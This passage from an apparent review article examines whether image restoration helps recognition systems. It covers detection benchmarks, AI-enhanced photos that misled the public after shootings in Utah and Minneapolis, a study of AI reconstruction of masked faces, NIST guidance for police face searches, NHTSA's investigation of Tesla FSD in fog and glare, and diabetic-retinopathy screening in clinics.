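The processing step reduces each image to k numbers, with k smaller than d. It preserves the difference between the classes and discards some of the noise. In the formula, k replaces d, so the error falls for every finite N. With S = 2.25, d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the error falls from 26.1 to 20.2 percent with 100 training images per class, but only from 7.1 to 6.9 percent with 10,000. As the amount of training data grows without limit, the error approaches 6.7 percent with or without the step. A program can learn this step from unlabelled images, so the step can add knowledge that the labelled images do not provide.

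Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with real networks. They added the same level of noise to the training and test images of CIFAR-10, then trained one ResNet-18 on the noisy images and another on denoised versions. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 other clean, unlabelled images. Denoising reduced the error rate, and the relative gain grew and then shrank as the number of labelled images increased. Converting the images into compact lists of features, also learned without labels, helped more than denoising, so the benefit does not require a better-looking picture.

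### The comparison that settles a claim

Many papers compare one recogniser's performance on degraded images and on restored ones. If it performs better on the restored images, restoration has reduced some of the mismatch with the recogniser's training images. But training the recogniser on degraded images might work as well or better, and would avoid running a second network. Showing that restoration is worth adding therefore requires results for the original recogniser on both degraded and restored images, and for a recogniser trained directly on degraded images.

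### Large gains on simulated damage, small ones on real damage

*Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (2018) found that removing haze from images first did not improve classification, either by neural networks or by an older kind of classifier. Heavy simulated haze had reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 71.7 percent on clear images to 21.7 percent. Haze removal has improved since, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

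Most later studies test object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, averaged over object classes. In the results below, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

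Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE-UIR*, trained a restoration model on aerial photographs with simulated fog, dust, rain, darkness and blur, alone or in pairs. They tested its effect on a detector, YOLO11s, trained only on clean images. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 57.40 on clean test images, 28.38 on degraded ones and 50.36 on restored ones, so restoration recovered 75.7 percent of the loss. On 500 real degraded photographs, restoration raised the score from 37.16 to 41.73.

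In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) also tested detectors on both kinds of image. They trained restoration models on simulated haze or darkness and used 4,322 real hazy photographs and 2,563 real dark ones as a further test. The table gives mAP for both studies.

| Damage, restorer and detector | Simulated, unrestored | Simulated, restored | Real, unrestored | Real, restored |
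|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed aerial damage, CoRE-UIR, YOLO11s | 28.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| Haze, ConvIR, YOLOv8 | 54.3 | 80.5 | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| Haze, ConvIR, RT-DETR | 51.5 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Haze, ConvIR, Faster R-CNN | 69.1 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Darkness, Retinexformer, YOLOv8 | 63.4 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 47.6 |

Removing haze raised RT-DETR's score by 24.5 points on simulated images but did not raise it on real ones. YOLOv8 did worse on real dark photographs after they were restored. Each restorer had trained on the kind of simulated damage used in the simulated test, so the real photographs were out-of-distribution for it. But the real photographs also show different scenes from the simulated ones, and nobody knows how well the detectors would do on clean versions of them. The real aerial photographs may also have been less damaged, since the detector scored 9 points higher on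 them before restoration.

As with PSNR, a restorer can score higher than other restorers without helping recognition. On the real dark photographs, YOLOv8 scored a point higher with Retinexformer than with another restorer, LLFormer, but scored lower with either than on the unrestored images. *Degradation-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration via Latent Prior Encoding* (Sharif, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) reports a lead of up to 7.40 mAP over other restorers, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

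### Against a detector trained on degraded images

Zhang and colleagues did not train a detector on degraded images, although their collection includes 86,400 degraded training images with the objects marked. The 75.7 percent is therefore good evidence that CoRE-UIR helps a detector that can't be retrained, but not that restoring images works better than retraining the detector on degraded ones.

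Dorise, Bellizzi and Hlimi (2026), in *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI*, compared object detection on original, degraded and restored images. They built a small restoration network to run on satellites and tested it on DIOR, a collection of 23,463 aerial and satellite images with 20 classes of object. They simulated blur and sensor noise at two levels, then trained a separate copy of the detector YOLOv11n on each kind of image and tested it on the same kind.

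| Training and test images | mAP, medium damage | mAP, heavy damage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.90 | 75.90 |
| Degraded | 73.33 | 67.30 |
| Restored | 75.52 | 72.37 |

Restoration recovered 85 percent of the loss under medium damage and 59 percent under heavy damage. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the restorer had learned from pairs of degraded and clean images, while the detector trained on degraded images never saw a clean one. YOLOv11n is the smallest version of its detector, so some of the gain may also come from adding a second network. Dorise and colleagues tested detection only on simulated damage. They also give only one figure for each condition, so the 2-point gain under medium damage could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

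The results of Zhao and colleagues on real photographs are less favourable to restoration. The unrestored YOLOv8 scores in the earlier table appear to come from a detector trained on clean images. When they trained YOLOv8 on simulated haze instead, it scored 49.3 on real haze, the same as ConvIR followed by YOLOv8. When they trained it on simulated darkness, it scored 51.6 on real dark photographs, 4 points more than with Retinexformer. Training the restorer and detector to suit each other raised the restored score in darkness to 49.5, still below 51.6. Another detector, YOLOv10, gave similar results. On haze it scored 46.0 with direct training and 46.1 with ConvIR, and in darkness it scored 50.6 with direct training and 47.6 with Retinexformer.

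### Why a restorer and a detector can make an unstable chain

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results of such chains to a difference in how sharply the restorer and the detector respond to small changes. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input. The chain's constant is at most the product of the two networks' constants. If the restorer can multiply a change by up to 3 and the detector by up to 30, the chain can multiply it by at most 90.

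Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly the outputs of the restorer and the detector respond to small changes around individual images. The values were between 1 and 3.5 for the restorer and nearly ten times as large for the detector. A restorer adjusts pixel values gradually, whereas a detector has to determine whether an object is present and how to label it. In one example, the restorer and detector, run in sequence, detected a car in one version of a photograph but missed it in another with a slightly different amount of haze. A slight change in haze also shifted nearly half of the detector's internal features, even after restoration.

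The product of the constants is only an upper limit, and it can greatly overstate the effect of haze. A perfect haze remover would turn two hazy versions of a scene into the same clean image, leaving the detector no difference to amplify. The constants are also hard to compare between networks. A restorer outputs pixel values while a detector outputs boxes and class scores, and changing the units of either output would change that network's constant. The shifted features and the missed car are more direct evidence of instability, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy the instability causes.

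Their remedy, LR-YOLO, uses restoration to train the detector instead of to prepare its input. A small additional network tries to reconstruct the clean image from the detector's early features, and the training program minimises

detection error + λ × restoration error + λₚ × sensitivity to the network's own weights

with λ = 10 and λₚ = 0.01. The restoration term encourages the early layers to keep the features that a clean image would show. It raised YOLOv8's score from 49.3 to 51.3 on real haze and from 51.6 to 53.6 in real darkness. Adding the sensitivity term brought the scores to 53.2 and 54.5, well above those of every chain tested. Clean images were therefore useful for training, even though the detector never received a restored photograph.

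The same experiments show that a detector does not need an accurate restoration. GDIP adjusts an image with simple filters that it learns together with the detector. On simulated haze, its output had a PSNR of 15.75 dB, compared with 25.44 dB for ConvIR, so its squared error was about nine times as large. YOLOv8 still scored 81.0 with GDIP and 80.5 with ConvIR, and on real haze it scored 50.3 and 49.3. Better detection after processing is therefore weak evidence that the processing recovered the scene. PSNR was a better guide to detection in the CoRE-UIR study, where the three restorers ranked in the same order on both measures, but all three had been trained to reproduce clean images.

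### A model that restores the image for itself

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, gave both jobs to one model. They started from BAGEL, a vision-language model that can also generate images, and trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to reconstruct clean images from the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C.
2. It produced several restorations of each image, and the training program favoured those with higher rewards. One reward was SSIM. The other measured whether a version of CLIP gave the restored and clean images similar features.
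3. It learned to answer questions by reasoning over the corrupted image and its own restoration together.

Restoring an image adds no information and may remove some. Keeping the corrupted image as well is a sensible precaution, because the model can then still use anything the restoration removed.

The main test was R-Bench, which uses images with realistic corruptions at three strengths. Robust-U1 scored 0.740 overall, compared with 0.577 for BAGEL and 0.502 for Robust-R1, an earlier model that describes the corruption in words. The next table gives the scores by task, averaged over the three strengths. The middle column shows results for a version of Robust-U1 that reasons without the restored image.

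| Task | BAGEL | Robust-U1 without the restored image | Robust-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| Open questions | 0.626 | 0.662 | 0.706 |
| Captions | 0.454 | 0.632 | 0.799 |
| Overall | 0.577 | 0.662 | 0.740 |

About half of the overall improvement remained without the restored image, so that half must have come from the rest of the training. The other half depended on the restored image, and this is the best evidence that restoration itself helped. The choice of rewards mattered much less. The overall score fell to 0.726 without the SSIM reward and to 0.724 without the CLIP reward.

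Captions account for about 70 percent of Robust-U1's improvement over BAGEL, and much of that probably has little to do with corruption. BAGEL's caption score was only 0.04 lower at the strongest corruption than at the weakest, yet Robust-U1 scored 0.36 higher than BAGEL even at the weakest. It more likely learned to write the kind of caption that scores well on the test.

Tang and colleagues also corrupted the pictures in three general question-answering tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

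| Test | BAGEL, clean | BAGEL, strongest corruption | Robust-U1, clean | Robust-U1, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 81.9 | 78.5 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| MMStar | 66.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.8 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 67.5 |

Corruption lowered Robust-U1's score by about half as many points as BAGEL's on MMMB and MMStar. On RealWorldQA, the two models' scores fell by almost the same amount, 5.4 and 5.6 points, and Robust-U1 already had nearly all of its lead on clean images.

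Robust-U1 was probably trained on the same types of corruption used to test it. Its first training stage used ImageNet-C, whose creators asked researchers to reserve those corruptions for testing. The later stages used training data from the Robust-R1 project, and the evaluation follows that project's procedure, in which a program applies several types of damage at several strengths. The pictures and questions differ between training and testing, but both probably include common types of damage such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. BAGEL did not receive this training, so its larger losses may partly reflect less training on those corruptions.

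## What happened when restored images and vision systems were used in the world

When people rely on a restored photograph or a vision system, an error can lead to a false accusation or a crash. Reports of such events show which errors people fail to catch, including some that no benchmark had simulated. These reports rarely include an error rate, because nobody counts the enhanced photographs that misled no one or the foggy drives that ended safely. Only the clinical studies below come close to counting every case.

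### A suspect's photograph in Utah

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published two photographs of a "person of interest". Some people found them too blurry and tried to clean them up with AI, according to FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*.

One of the resulting pictures came from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, posted it as a "much clearer image of the suspect". PolitiFact reports that the office later edited the post to say the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. In the pictures it altered, Grok replaced the flag design on the man's shirt with random shapes and distorted his sunglasses. When asked to improve another of the images, it turned the man into a lookalike of the Venezuelan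 president, Nicolás Maduro.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the sheriff's picture with the FBI's original. The sheriff's version had waxy skin, a watch that the original lacked, a meaningless symbol on the cap and an extra person in the background. After police arrested a suspect, many users treated the restored image as the reference for his appearance. They found that the ears and mouth in his mugshot differed from the generated face and claimed that the FBI had caught the wrong man.

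Grok also named the wrong person as the suspect in ten posts that CBS News found. A chatbot can make this mistake without restoring a photograph, so these posts are not evidence about restoration.

### Two shootings in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent in a frame from an eyewitness video, and it produced a realistic bare face. The video contained almost no information about the features under the mask, so those in Grok's image had to come from its prior.

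NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how the picture spread that evening with the name Steve Grove. By the next day, people had turned their anger on at least two men with that name, none of whom had anything to do with the shooting. One is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Another owns a gun shop in Missouri and told PolitiFact that Meta had removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

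It is uncertain how much the picture contributed to this. Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who later ran an experiment on unmasking, write that the picture led to the misidentification. NPR reported at the time that the origin of the name was unclear. Nobody has shown that someone matched the generated face to a photograph of either man. The name may have started as a guess that the face then made more believable.

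Later that month federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Someone used AI to enhance a blurred frame from a video of the shooting, and users shared the result thousands of times. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that in the enhanced image a kneeling agent had no head or hands, a leg merged into a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot had become something like a jagged rock. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture during a speech in the US Senate, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula.

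The false detail bore on a dispute about Pretti's gun. The Homeland Security secretary reportedly said that he had been brandishing it, while local authorities said that agents had already taken it from him. Some viewers thought the enhanced frame showed a gun in his hand. Lead Stories (2026) notes that the original videos show an agent disarming him before that moment. Other users tried to match the blurred weapon to an official photograph of Pretti's gun. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat, quoted in CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings*, said that the enhancement tools produced sharp, detailed weapons that did not match it.

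Some of these errors, such as an agent with no head, were visible to anyone who looked closely. But an invented jaw looks normal, and a viewer can find the mistake only by comparing the image with a photograph of the right person.

### Can an AI tool rebuild a hidden face?

Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how well three commercial tools reconstruct hidden faces. They used OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 (through ChatGPT), Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, and Grok. The first test went as follows:

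1. Take photographs of 400 different people and remove everything below the bridge of the nose.
2. Ask each tool for an image of the full face. Grok could be used only through its website, so it received 80 of the photographs.
3. Pass the original and the rebuilt face through ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

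similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, Cooper and Farid scored 100 pairs of ordinary photographs, with each pair showing the same person in two settings. They also scored pairs showing different people of the same gender and race.

A second test used news photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks. ChatGPT and Gemini removed the masks, and the results were compared with the senators' official portraits.

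| Images compared | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of one person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Photographs of two different people | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Lower half rebuilt by Gemini, and the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Lower half rebuilt by Grok, and the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Lower half rebuilt by ChatGPT, and the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Real mask removed by ChatGPT, and the portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
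| Real mask removed by Gemini, and the portrait | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The rebuilt faces' similarity scores fall between those for the same person and those for strangers. Using these scores for identification requires a threshold above which two faces count as a match. Raising the threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more true matches. Cooper and Farid set five thresholds by the share of strangers each would accept, and measured how often the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits. They repeated this with a newer recognition network, AdaFace. The last column shows how many strangers each threshold would be expected to accept in a search through one million.

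| Strangers accepted | Senators rejected, ArcFace | Senators rejected, AdaFace | False matches per million strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 28.6% | 23.1% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 40.7% | 33.8% | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 52.3% | 44.5% | 1 |

With two ordinary photographs of one person, the rejection rate never exceeded 0.005 percent. At the threshold in the first row, about 92 percent of the senators matched. But someone searching for an unknown agent has no short list of suspects, and at that threshold the true match would be mixed in with thousands of strangers. At the strictest threshold, the search would return only about one stranger but would miss the right person more than half the time.

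The result also varies by chance. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same photograph of a senator 100 times, the similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, and with Gemini it ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. The thresholds in the table run from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the same photograph could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

Cooper and Farid give several caveats. In the first test, the original and rebuilt faces share the same pose and lighting, which may raise the scores. But removing the whole lower half of the face is harsher than a mask, which shows some of the shape beneath it. The tools may also have been trained on many photographs of senators, and would probably do worse on an unknown person. The test with real masks did not include Grok, the tool used in the Minneapolis case.

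Cooper and Farid set the thresholds using ordinary photographs of strangers, so the share of strangers that a face unmasked by the tools would match is unknown. It could be higher than for ordinary photographs if the tools tend to produce typical faces. They also report no score for the masked photographs before the tools altered them. Part of the similarity must come from the eyes and forehead, which the masks left visible, so without that baseline we cannot tell whether the invented lower half helped or harmed recognition.

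Cooper and Farid argue that the main obstacle is the difficulty of identifying people whose faces are covered, since methods built for that task also struggle to do it reliably. Newer tools may still score higher.

Restoration benchmarks were not designed to measure whether a restored face is the right person's. The raters in the study by Yin and colleagues, for example, could not judge this.

### Guidance for police searches

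When police use face recognition, an examiner submits a photograph and a program returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity, from a database such as a mugshot collection. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted guidance on its website about restoring the photograph before submitting it. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* covers generative restoration in general, but most of its examples come from GFP-GAN, an adversarial network for restoring faces.

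According to the guidance, restoring an image may bring the true match into the candidate list or remove it. In one of the document's examples, a search using an unaltered frame from a security camera returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After a program enlarged and sharpened the frame, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates. The program had changed the apparent shape of the mouth and added colour and detail around the eyes.

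Restoration can also give the wrong people high match scores in a face search, even when the restored image looks better to an examiner. If the training images mostly show one age group or race, the restored face may look more like that group, and the search will then favour people who resemble the altered face.

The guidance permits generative tools only with "extreme caution" and requires examiners to judge whether a candidate is a possible match by comparing the candidate with the original image, never the restored one. This prevents the mistake that users made with the Kirk suspect's mugshot. It protects less well against a lookalike, because the original may be too blurred to rule one out. It also doesn't help if the search with the restored image leaves the true match off the candidate list. Searching with the original as well would reduce that risk.

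The evidence is a handful of pictures, which show that restoration can harm a search but not how often it does. The document notes that there was no known research on how widely investigators use these tools with face recognition.

### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver.

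In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after receiving reports of four crashes with FSD engaged in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes found through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

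Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA did not yet know which cars had the updated detection system.

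#### What the recognition benchmarks leave out

A corruption test such as ImageNet-C requires a model to label every image, however foggy. FSD must also detect when its view has become unreliable. Two systems that are equally accurate in fog can differ greatly in safety if only one warns the driver.

The warning also has to come early enough for the driver to brake, and a test on separate photographs cannot measure whether it does. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 60 metres before starting to brake.

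Making the system more sensitive is not enough either. If it sounds an alert when the estimated probability of a degraded view exceeds a threshold, lowering that threshold produces earlier warnings but also more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asked for the thresholds and the numbers of correct and false detections. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data. Distribution shift would be a likely cause of the failures if there were few such examples. Otherwise, the failures would need another explanation, such as a badly chosen threshold.

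The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked whether Tesla's public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match what the system can do. A driver who believes the post has less reason to watch the road closely in snow or fog.

#### Status of the investigation, and the missing rate

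In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation, which can lead to a recall. The agency estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall, so it has not yet established that FSD has a safety defect.

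The nine crashes among millions of cars cannot be turned into a crash rate. The count is probably too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The distance driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust is also unknown. Tesla has posted that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year, but this includes manual driving and clear weather.

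NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would separate FSD from manual driving but would not show how many miles were driven in fog. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of people driving similar cars manually in the same conditions. The investigation is therefore good evidence of a specific way the system fails, but it cannot show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than a human driver in fog.

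### Eye screening in clinics

Clinical studies can supply the missing rate, because researchers can decide in advance which patients to include and check the system's answer for each one. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a common subject of these studies. It can cause blindness, treatment works best early, and many places have too few specialists to examine everyone at risk.

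Google developed a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. It found 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74 percent for the programme's human graders, with slightly more false alarms.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied the system in use at 11 Thai clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), they report that the system rejected 21 percent of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, which made good images harder to obtain. Patients whose images the system rejected were told to see a specialist,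 sometimes far away, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

All of this is consistent with the 97 percent figure. The network rejected poor photographs, the kind of safeguard that investigators found lacking in FSD. But each rejection burdened the patient, which a test on only gradable photographs could not measure.

Later results were better. In a 2022 trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists who read the same photographs. Their false-alarm rates were almost the same.

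The largest check of routine use comes from southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Arthur Brant and colleagues randomly sampled about 1 percent of the patients screened with Google's system at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Ophthalmologists in the United States regraded the photographs. Of 4,537 patients, 3,941 had photographs good enough to grade. Among these, the system flagged 97.0 percent of those with severe disease and cleared 96.4 percent of the others.

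Because the sample was random, these rates can be applied to the whole programme. Of every 1,000 patients, about 869 would have gradable photographs, and about 32 of those would have severe disease. The system would find 31 of them and also flag about 30 people without severe disease. The other 131 patients would have no gradable photograph. If the clinic sent all of them to a specialist, they would outnumber the flagged patients by about two to one. Better cameras or more time for retakes might save specialists more work than a more accurate network would.

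The good results come from one company's system and may not apply to others. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven screening programs from five companies on stored photographs of 23,724 US veterans. The programs detected from 51 to 86 percent of referable cases, depending on the program.
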